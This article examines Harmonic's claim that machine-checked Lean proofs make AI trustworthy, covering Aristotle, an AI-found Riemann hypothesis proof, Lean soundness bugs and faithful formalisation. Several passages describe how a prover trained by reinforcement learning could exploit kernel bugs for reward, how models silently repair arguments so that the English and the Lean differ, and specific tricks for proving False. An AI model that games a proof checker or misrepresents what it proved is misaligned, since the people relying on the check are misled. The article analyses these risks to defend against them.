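# Harmonic's case that formally verified reasoning makes AI trustworthy

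## What does Harmonic argue, and why does it start with mathematics?

Formal verification means using a computer to check, step by step, that a mathematical statement follows from its assumptions, or that a program or circuit has a stated property. For decades it was slow because specialists had to write every proof by hand. AI models can now write many of those proofs, and the company Harmonic has based a general argument about trust in AI on that ability. Harmonic argues that people can rely on an AI system if it outputs its reasoning in a form that a machine can check, whatever goes on inside the model.

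Tudor Achim, the chief executive, and Vlad Tenev, who also runs the brokerage Robinhood, founded Harmonic in 2023, according to Cavaglioni (2025). In November 2025 the company raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It still had fewer than thirty staff when the chipmaker Nvidia joined the round, Axios reported in *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*. Its product, Aristotle, uses language models to search for proofs and reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic's stated goal is "mathematical superintelligence", by which Tenev means artificial intelligence combined with formal verification.

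### A small theorem in Lean

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. Several such languages exist, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, writes Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Leonardo de Moura created it to verify software. Mathematicians then took it up in numbers that nobody had expected, as Tenev recounted in a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*

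In ordinary programming, a type is the kind of thing a value can be, such as a number or a piece of text. In Lean a mathematical statement is also a type, and the values of that type are its proofs. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

The first line is the statement. `A`, `B` and `C` stand for any three propositions. The assumptions are `a`, a proof of `A`; `f`, which turns a proof of `A` into a proof of `B`; and `g`, which turns a proof of `B` into a proof of `C`. The conclusion, after the last colon, is `C`. The second line is the proof. It applies `f` to `a` to get a proof of `B`, then applies `g` to that to get a proof of `C`. If someone wrote `g a` instead, the file would not compile, because `g` takes a proof of `B` and `a` is a proof of `A`.

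Lean checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel. Achim explained it with a chess analogy in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an early-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. A theorem is like the claim that play can get from one position on the board to another, and a proof is the list of moves. The kernel checks each move against the rules, regardless of whether the move is clever or who or what proposed it.

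Standard Lean mathematics assumes three axioms beyond the rules of its underlying logic. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. When a relation sorts objects into classes, quotient soundness makes the classes of related objects equal. The axiom of choice lets one pick a member from any nonempty collection. The little theorem above needs none of these axioms, but proofs in analysis often use all three.

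Most people don't start from the axioms but from Mathlib, a free library of definitions and proved theorems that mathematicians have written and vetted together. They use its theorems as a programmer uses library functions. When Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, the system cited the existing Mathlib theorem for that fact.

Lean keeps the statement to be proved, called the specification, separate from the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a faulty specification in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. The line compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will compile,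 so the mistake does no harm here, but a person still has to read the statement to see that it is not the intended theorem.

### The argument

The founders have never published their case as a formal argument. Assembled from their launch statement and interviews, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mathematics is reasoning. Achim describes it as breaking an understanding into small logical steps that other people can follow and verify, and he counts doing one's taxes as an instance.
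2. People trust an answer by checking the steps behind it. Harmonic opened its launch statement with this premise.
3. AI systems will produce more reasoning than people can check. Tenev imagines proofs growing within five years from five or ten pages to 5,000, which nobody will read.
4. Machine checking stays cheap. If the reasoning is formal, the effort of validating it need not grow in step with its length.
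5. So trust should rest on the output, once a machine has checked it, and nobody has to understand the model first.

"Mathematics is reasoning" contains two claims. The first, and the only one the argument about trust depends on, is that any chain of deductions people can explain to each other can also be written in Lean. Achim relied on this claim when Labenz asked how a purely formal system could make a discovery like Einstein's. He answered that Einstein overturned common sense about space but could still state his theory rigorously in differential geometry. The second claim is that mathematical skill carries over to other work. Tenev told Sequoia Capital that code and contracts came easily to him after years of abstract algebra, and he expects mathematical ability to carry over in AI models the same way. One career is weak evidence for this, though Achim adds that training on code already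 improves models' scores on reasoning tests. The founders disagree about how far the ability will carry over, with Tenev hopeful that it will extend to history essays and Achim doubtful.

Recent retractions support the idea that reading is a weak check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and all three lacked Lean code, according to Xena. Three papers are a small sample, and papers without Lean code may also have received less attention in other ways.

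The premise that longer proofs are no harder to check is true of human effort but much less true of computing, because the kernel has to visit every step. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is still very little compared with the work of reading 13 million lines. A person has to read only the specification and the definitions it uses, which is very little for Fermat's Last Theorem, though the saving shrinks as statements get longer.

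Harmonic's conclusion differs from that of much of the research on AI safety. Labenz asked whether the company had done any interpretability work, the study of what happens inside a model. Achim replied that people often use interpretability as a proxy for trustworthiness, to make sure that the system does the right thing and follows the user's intent. Harmonic had instead chosen Lean at the beginning. He considers a Lean proof the most interpretable output possible, because a computer can check it and a reader can click from any step down to the underlying definitions. On this view, the model can reach the proof by any route. "We've solved the trustworthiness question upfront by focusing on formally verified output," he told The Cognitive Revolution.

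A safety researcher who looks inside a model wants to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tried, but a Lean proof establishes only one theorem. That is enough if people want only theorems from the system, which was roughly Harmonic's position in early 2026, when Tenev could say that Aristotle's contact with the outside world consisted of Lean files. In its launch statement, Harmonic goes much further. It says that AI needs verifiable reasoning to be truthful, explainable and "aligned with us", and predicts that models with such reasoning will be "fundamentally safe in ways that the current generation of models are not". Correct theorems are not enough to establish this, and the numbered argument contains no premise about what a system does apart from its proofs.

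### Why mathematics came first

The same launch statement lists aerospace, chip design, industrial systems and healthcare as the industries that stand to benefit. But Harmonic started with mathematics, largely for reasons related to training.

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. For most tasks somebody has to judge success, but Lean's kernel checks proofs automatically and rejects wrong ones, however fluent they are. The founders also like that there is always a harder theorem to prove, whereas a program that plays Go against itself eventually approaches perfect play and stops improving. Achim added, in the interview with Sequoia Capital, that Lean gives only a verdict of right or wrong. It doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close, so getting a model to improve quickly remained a research problem.

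Data was the other difficulty. Mathlib's general, compact style suits a reference work but makes it poor practice material for solving problems. Harmonic therefore had its models generate most of their own training data, starting from very simple facts. Tenev suggested using the number of lines of Lean in a solution as a rough measure of a problem's difficulty, so that the problems could get harder in stages.

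In Harmonic's first published results, Aristotle solved fewer problems when every step had to be formally checked. Harmonic tested it on MiniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition-style problems, part of which the company held back from training. Aristotle solved 83% when outside algebra software could settle simple sub-problems without a check on its answers, and 63% when every step had to be in Lean.

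### The Riemann hypothesis, imagined and proved

Achim traces the company to a thought experiment. Language models did elementary-school mathematics badly in 2022 and had progressed to doing high-school mathematics badly by 2023. Achim imagined that trend continuing for ten years and someone then asking a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The model might return 100,000 pages. Achim would throw them in the trash, because they would probably contain a mistake and no human could understand the whole argument. This led the founders to hypothesize that formal output would make such a proof both certain and understandable, and would also make training more efficient.

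The event came earlier than 2029, the year Tenev had guessed in his 2024 interview. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that number a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages, which is close to Achim's invented figure.

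Volunteers checked the proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It helped that the specification was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Experts had vetted that statement without any particular proof in mind. The volunteers put it in a separate file and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

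Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the work through Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, but the verdict came from the kernels, and he published his scripts so that others can repeat the run. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements. That version also passed, after five hours under six kernels.

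By contrast, Alessandro Masullo wrote his 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's release, when another mathematician had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had found problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

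So Harmonic was right about certainty. Mathematicians accepted a machine's proof almost at once because it was formal, even though it was far too long to read. The forecast that formal output would be digestible has been less accurate so far. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but its argument for the Riemann hypothesis still depends on thirteen intermediate claims that the guide does not prove. Torres notes that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects extracting the ideas to take years. The cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 is encouraging, because checkers can confirm that a rewritten proof still proves the same theorem, but the 76,000 lines of Lean still don't explain why the theorem is true.

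### Whether the method needs Harmonic

Another company's general-purpose model proved the Riemann hypothesis without Aristotle. A smaller comparison from June 2026 points the same way. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns whole research papers into Lean. It coordinates many copies of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, each with a narrow job such as drafting the skeleton of the proof, auditing the statements or proving a single lemma. They tried it on two recent number theory papers that together settle four problems of Paul Erdős. The system proved all seven target theorems, and each of three runs cost between $189 and $624.

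Aristotle received the same papers and target statements. On the first paper, it worked for 40 hours and produced 751 lines, with gaps at the paper's two hardest results. It marked each gap with `sorry`, the Lean keyword for a missing proof. On the second, after 24 hours, it returned a 24-line file whose only theorem had `sorry` in place of a proof. Aristotle at least left its failures visible, as Harmonic's method promises.

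These results come from the rival system's designers, and the choice of papers was not their only advantage. An earlier version of LeanMarathon had spent about twelve days on the first paper and stalled with 26 gaps and none of the main theorems proved. Zhang and colleagues studied that failure, redesigned the system and started again on the same paper. Harmonic had no comparable chance to adapt Aristotle. According to Tenev, Harmonic also revises its system almost daily, so a result from June may not describe the current product.

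Two papers are too few to rank the systems, but together with the Riemann proof they show that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can write proofs for the kernel to check that are as hard as any Harmonic has aimed to produce. The case for trusting checked output therefore does not depend on Harmonic's commercial success. Neither episode gives much support to the founders' other hypothesis, that formal output makes training more efficient, because both relied on models from companies with far greater resources.

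## Does machine checking remove hallucination?

Harmonic has advertised Aristotle's output as "hallucination-free", while Achim has called hallucinations "a key part of a reasoning system". A hallucination is a false output that a model presents as if it were true. The two statements refer to different stages of the work. The language models inside Aristotle regularly produce false steps, but Lean's kernel rejects proofs that rely on them, so the user receives only a proof that compiled. The answer can still be wrong in several ways, most of which have little to do with the proof itself.

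### How Aristotle finds a proof

The Harmonic Team's technical report *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system with three parts. Harmonic has kept changing the system since, so the current product may work differently.

The core is a search program that tries to fill the gaps in a Lean file. It keeps a list of goals, which are statements still to prove. A large language model proposes a step, which is a short piece of Lean code. Lean runs the step and returns either an error or the goals that remain. For instance, splitting an assumption "A or B" into its two cases turns one goal into two. To prove a goal, the search needs to find only one step whose remaining goals it can all prove.

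The same language model also scores the goals. The search picks the step that looks most promising, then works on the hardest goal that step creates, because that is where the attempt is most likely to fail. It also tries to disprove goals so that it can abandon false ones.

For harder theorems, Aristotle also uses a model that works in ordinary language. The model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs, and translates each lemma's statement into Lean, using Lean's error messages to correct mistakes. The search then tries to prove the lemmas before the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model revises the list of lemmas based on which ones were proved.

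The Harmonic Team calls this process noisy. The informal proofs typically have gaps, and some lemma statements are still wrong after correction. A bad lemma wastes computing time but does no other harm. If it is false, the search should fail to prove it, and if it is true but irrelevant, the final proof can leave it out. The theorem to be proved stays the same throughout.

The remaining part solves plane geometry problems outside Lean by applying geometric rules and algebra to a diagram. Harmonic still required machine-verified solutions to these problems.

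Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Harmonic published Lean proofs of all five. The other AI systems that reached gold standard that year also failed to solve the sixth problem. For problems that required finding an unknown number, a language model with programming tools guessed candidate answers before Aristotle tried to prove one.

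One of the solutions shows how the filter works. Problem 4 concerns infinite sequences of positive integers. In its informal proof, Aristotle argued that once a term is smaller than the one before, the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", and that this is possible only if the sequence eventually becomes constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant. Aristotle had used "decreasing" for sequences that always fall, sequences that never rise and sequences that fall at some point. A tired reader might well miss this error. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the logic while writing the proof in Lean. This fits Achim's remark, since the flawed argument already contained most of what the correct one needed.

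### The kernel and the axioms

Someone who relies on a checked answer is relying on four things:

1. The kernel accepts only valid proofs, and the axioms do not contradict each other.
2. The definitions in the statement mean what their names suggest.
3. The formal statement says what the person who asked the question meant. This is called faithful formalisation.
4. Any explanation in English matches the proof that the kernel checked.

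The kernel, the axioms and the definitions are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to establish the claim.

The kernel is small so that experts can examine it closely, but it has had bugs. The worst kind lets it accept a proof of `False`, Lean's built-in contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

Lean's developers released fixes for two such bugs within a week in July 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one of them with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that bug, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways, so the bug added little risk.

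The other bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. The disproof had no gaps marked `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`. The developers say they pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

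This bug also got past the tool that Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. Lean advises users to write the theorem statement in a separate file and give it, along with the proposed proof, to a program called comparator. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file. Lean's *Comparator* page explains that users can add a separately written checker called nanoda. Nanoda did not have the July bug. According to Lean's notes, however, it had a different bug that its developers had only just fixed, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

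*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean that the security firm Trail of Bits found in September while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text. It let Lean display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

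AI models helped expose all three flaws. That is good for Lean in the long run, but it also means that models can now find such bugs. A prover trained by reinforcement learning can become one of the "malicious" programs described in Lean's documentation without any malice, because exploiting a kernel bug can earn it the same reward as a proof. Running several independent checkers is the best available defence, since a false proof then has to pass all of them. The short version of the Riemann proof, which passed under six kernels, is much safer in this respect than a proof that one person has compiled once.

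Jason Rute (2025) pointed out in a December post on the Lean forum that a proof can mislead without any bug if someone places contradictory assumptions before the theorem. If a file assumes that some natural number is smaller than 0, any theorem that uses the assumption is provable and worthless. Rute had found such tricks rare so far. He was also wary of extra axioms because he thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can at least list the axioms a theorem depends on, as it did in Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof.

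Definitions are harder to check. Rute's September 2025 checklist for AI-written proofs lists several reasons a statement might not mean what it appears to mean: a mistake in an AI-written definition or in Mathlib, a misleading display, or code that changes the meaning of a symbol.

### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, asked Aristotle to solve problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. It returned a Lean proof within hours.

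The problem involves several different whole-number bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of numbers, one for each base, where each number's digits in its base are all 0 or 1.

A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base *d* is a sum of distinct powers of *d*, so the question is which integers are sums of terms from a combined list of powers. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Brown's criterion, a known result, applies to lists that start with 1 and never decrease. If no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once.

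The list passes this test. Let *x* be any term. For each base *d*, let *dᵐ* be the first power that does not appear before *x*, so *dᵐ* is at least *x*. The earlier powers of *d* add up to (*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding over all the bases and using the condition on the fractions gives at least *x* − 1. So *x* exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by at most 1, which solves the problem for all positive integers, not just large ones.

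This is too easy for a problem that had been open for decades. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left the hypothesis out of two. The original version, from a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, excludes the smallest powers, including all the 1s, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, the estimate above can fall short. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its library of formally stated conjectures, includes both versions. In May 2026 it credited Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the easier version and listed no solver for the harder one.

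Nguyễn (2025) opened the discussion in a forum thread titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Buzzard asked, "before everyone goes crazy", for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. Bloom put its difficulty at the level of a competition problem and speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it. Tenev said of the result that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute".

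Nothing had gone wrong in Lean. Alexeev had formalised a slightly stronger form of the website's statement, and Erdős had in fact published that question. The hypothesis was omitted in 1997. In another of the problems, number 480, a mistake in the translation into Lean allowed a trivial proof.

A misstatement that makes a theorem false is easier to catch than one that makes it true and easy to prove. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on several chapters of Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis, Aristotle found counterexamples to four of the exercises. But if a misstatement makes a theorem true and easy, the proof compiles without any warning. When a prover attempts hundreds of open problems, its successes will include a disproportionate share of those misstated in this way, because they are the easiest to prove.

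### When the English and the Lean differ

Most people who want to understand a machine's proof will read an explanation in English, which the kernel does not check. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) studied a prominent example. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code that it described as formalising the paper's results.

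One lemma in the paper is about undoing a derivative. *F* is a smooth function on a two-dimensional torus, with average value zero, and *N* stands for the derivative in one fixed direction. *N*⁻¹*F* is then the function, also with average zero, whose derivative in that direction is *F*. If ‖*G*‖ᵣ means the largest size reached by *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, the estimates are:

- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
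- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here *C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires controlling one more derivative of *F*. The difference comes from how each proof sums a Fourier series, which breaks *F* into waves of frequency *k*. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies a wave by about |*k*|ᵐ, and undoing *N* multiplies it by at most about one more factor of |*k*|. Controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* makes its waves shrink like |*k*|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, so the terms of the sum shrink like |*k*|⁻³. With *m* + 5 derivatives, the terms shrink like |*k*|⁻⁴. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the mismatch does not suggest that the paper's estimate is false.

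In another example, a bound on a pressure term, the Lean version includes an extra quantity and has a substantially different proof. The paper uses a published theorem, while the Lean proof uses only a simpler version of it.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They object that the code gives no assurance about the written argument, which therefore needs ordinary peer review.

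They demonstrate the cause with school algebra. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of this, based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). If the only test is whether the code compiles, a model does better by fixing a broken argument than by translating it.

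Aristotle did the same with its olympiad argument about decreasing sequences. The repair was welcome there because the goal was to prove a theorem, but such a repair is a problem when someone wants to know whether the argument they read is right. The Harmonic Team suggests that the comments in Aristotle's finished Lean code give a corrected informal account, since they follow the structure of the checked proof. That is plausible, but Lean ignores comments, so code with a false comment would still compile. This weakens Harmonic's promise of explainable output more than its promise of correct theorems.

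### Why faithful translation is hard

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation. Suppose a textbook describes an infinite list of polynomials and picks one, *p*. It defines *n*\* as the least natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *xₖ*) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It sets *r* = 1/(*n*\* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The algebra is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then neither *n*\* nor *r* exists, and a faithful translator should refuse the sentence. To know when to refuse, the translator must work out whether *n*\* exists. When *k* is at least 9, no algorithm can do this for every polynomial on the list, even with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop.

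The proof turns a computer program into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Mathematicians showed that every program has such an equation when they settled Hilbert's tenth problem. Deciding whether *n*\* exists can therefore amount to deciding whether a program runs forever on at least one input, which is harder than deciding whether a single run stops. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" make the question harder still, without limit.

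Lean does not reject the bad translation either. When *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so *n*\* does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A natural-looking translation therefore compiles and sets *n*\* to 0 and *r* to 1.

The theorem applies to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text. People could not do that either, and a human translator would probably write "assuming *n*\* exists" and continue. The theorem rules out a perfect automatic translator but gives little indication of how often a good one would fail on ordinary mathematics.

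### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Defenders of formal proof reply that, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *To clear up a few misconceptions* makes this argument about another Erdős problem. Its Lean statement is only a few lines long. Checking that it matches what Erdős intended takes some knowledge of Lean, but is easier than finding an error on an obscure line of a long proof. Even so, an older formulation of the problem was further from the intended question. The commenter also suggests being suspicious when a supposedly hard problem has a very short proof, which would have raised doubts about problem 124.

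Careful users do not let the AI write the final statement. At the olympiad, people at Harmonic translated the problems into Lean, the only formalisation they did by hand. Comparator is built around the same practice, and the volunteers who checked the Riemann proof also followed it.

I think this reply largely succeeds for a famous theorem about familiar objects.

Harmonic's case is weaker when the statement needs new definitions. In the thread on problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and as of November 2025 Mathlib had no definition of either.

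The reply is weakest when AI writes the statements in bulk. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised. Bastounis and colleagues report that when Lean users examined the work, Jack McCarthy could not find one of those formalised statements without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking of whether the Lean statements matched the originals.

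Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. A wrong definition does change the meaning of every later statement that depends on it. But the warning is too strong for theorems, because a theorem with a misleading name is still proved, and Lean uses only the proved statement.

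## How far can the method reach beyond mathematics?

Mathematicians had agreed on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge and Claude proved it. Most programs have no such statement, and many everyday questions can't have one. Even so, Tenev told Axios he foresees AI generating the vast majority of software and hardware, and people being able to rely on it because of formal verification.

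Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that the method is limited to problems where people can agree on what counts as a valid sequence of reasoning steps. That covers a lot, but a checked answer also needs a specification and some assumptions, which are harder to supply for machines than for programs, and harder still for the news.

### Programs with a written specification

Software is close to mathematics because programmers already reason in steps. An engineer who writes a loop thinks that if the input lies in one range, the output must lie in another. Achim says that Aristotle's users have begun to prove such things. Some write cryptographic code and ask whether two different inputs could ever give the same output. That is the right question for a cipher with a fixed key, which must be reversible. But a hash function maps inputs of any length to a fixed number of bits, so even a correct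 one must give some inputs the same output.

Researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta built a benchmark called VERINA to test this kind of work. In the form Harmonic used, each of its 189 entries has four parts:

- The precondition is what the program may assume about its input.
- The implementation is the program itself.
- The postcondition is what must be true of the result.
- The proof goal is that every run that meets the precondition also meets the postcondition.

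One entry computes the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, the answer is 2, the length of the subsequence 1, 2. The precondition allows any list of integers. The postcondition builds every subsequence, keeps the strictly increasing ones, and requires the result to be the length of the longest. A list of 40 numbers has more than a trillion subsequences, so this would be an impractical way to compute the answer. But a specification only has to be correct, and a reader can see that this one is. The program can use any faster method, provided someone proves that it meets the same condition.

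Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the entries and disproved 23. The company counted both in the 96.8% score it announced on the Lean forum in December 2025 (Shanker 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*). That score is a fair measure of the prover, which settled all but six entries. The 23 disproved entries are more interesting for anyone who wants correct software, because they show that about 12% of the benchmark was false as stated, even though specialists had designed it for this purpose.

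One of the 23 is a program that returns the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with *k* = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice and 2 occurs once, so the program should return 4 and 1. The postcondition also requires equally frequent numbers to be returned in the order they first appear in the list, so [4, 1] passes and [1, 4] fails. The program's answer failed, so if it picked the right two numbers, it must have returned [1, 4]. That answer would satisfy anyone who had asked only for the two most frequent numbers.

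In a list of highlights, Harmonic describes this example as a proof that the algorithm has a bug, but further down it explains that the postcondition was wrong. A disproof in Lean establishes only that the program and the specification are inconsistent, so a person has to work out which one to change.

The specifications behind the 160 successful proofs could also contain mistakes, because the proof checker gives no warning when a specification is too weak, just as it gives none when a theorem is misstated in a way that makes it easy to prove. If the postcondition for a sorting program required only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

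### What `native_decide` adds to the trusted base

The disproof of the top-*k* program ends with a Lean command called `native_decide`. Ordinarily, Lean's kernel would work through the calculation itself. According to Lean's documentation, `native_decide` instead compiles the claim, runs it as a program and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom that the claim holds. The kernel checks the rest of the proof but accepts this axiom without proof.

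Anyone who relies on a result proved with `native_decide` must trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro and Srinivas, 2025) explains that they must also trust any instructions programmers have given the compiler to replace one piece of code with another. Mario Carneiro therefore regards `native_decide` as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

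In the same month, Rute posted a short proof of `False` that exploits such a mismatch. It uses a function that reads a counter of how much work Lean has done. In Lean's logic, a function always gives the same output for the same input, so two calls with the number 100 must return the same result. In the compiled program, the counter changes between the calls, so the results differ. `native_decide` accepts that difference as a fact, which contradicts the equality that holds in Lean's logic.

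The danger is slight for the top-*k* example, because anyone can run the program on five numbers and check the answer. It would matter more in a proof that a program is correct for every input, because nobody can confirm that by trying cases. A reader can still spot such a theorem, because the list of axioms behind it includes one with `_native` in its name, as Lean's reference manual explains.

### From an algorithm to a working program

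People sometimes verify an algorithm instead of the software that runs it. In *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points*, Nanniyur and Jayanti (2026) used Aristotle to verify Toom-Cook multiplication, a family of fast methods for multiplying very large integers. These methods cut each number into pieces, treat the pieces as the coefficients of a polynomial, and evaluate both polynomials at several chosen points. They then multiply the two values at each point, using the same method again if the values are still large, and recover the answer from those products.

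One difficulty is proving that this process stops. Suppose the program cuts nine-digit numbers into three pieces and one of the chosen points is 1,000. The number 123,456,789 becomes the polynomial 123*u*² + 456*u* + 789, whose value at *u* = 1,000 is 123,456,789 again. The multiplication that should have been smaller is the original one, so the program would repeat it forever.

Nanniyur and Jayanti derived a size below which the program must switch to ordinary multiplication. If the larger number has *P* digits and the program splits both numbers into *k* pieces, the new numbers have at most *P*/*k* + *C* digits, where *C* depends on the chosen points but not on the numbers. This is less than *P* whenever *P* is greater than *Ck*/(*k* − 1). If 1,000 is the largest point in the example, *C* is 8 and the threshold is 12 digits, so the program multiplies nine-digit numbers directly.

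The two researchers defined the algorithm and stated the main lemmas themselves, and Aristotle helped prove them. They say they verified an abstract description, not a particular implementation, so a version written in C could still access memory past the end of a block. The proof also leaves out the extra "point at infinity" that many practical versions use.

### C programs and circuits

On 27 October 2026 Harmonic released a version of Aristotle for working code. It checks programs in C, which is common in operating systems and embedded devices, and circuit designs in Verilog. According to Harmonic's product page (also titled *Aristotle*), a conventional compiler that uses no AI turns the code into Lean. Aristotle then searches for proofs, and the kernel checks them.

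Engineers can write the required properties into the code as assertions, or describe them in English for AI to translate. Aristotle also analyses the code and suggests others, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026). It reports each property as proved, with a list of the assumptions behind the proof; refuted, with an input that makes the code fail; or unresolved.

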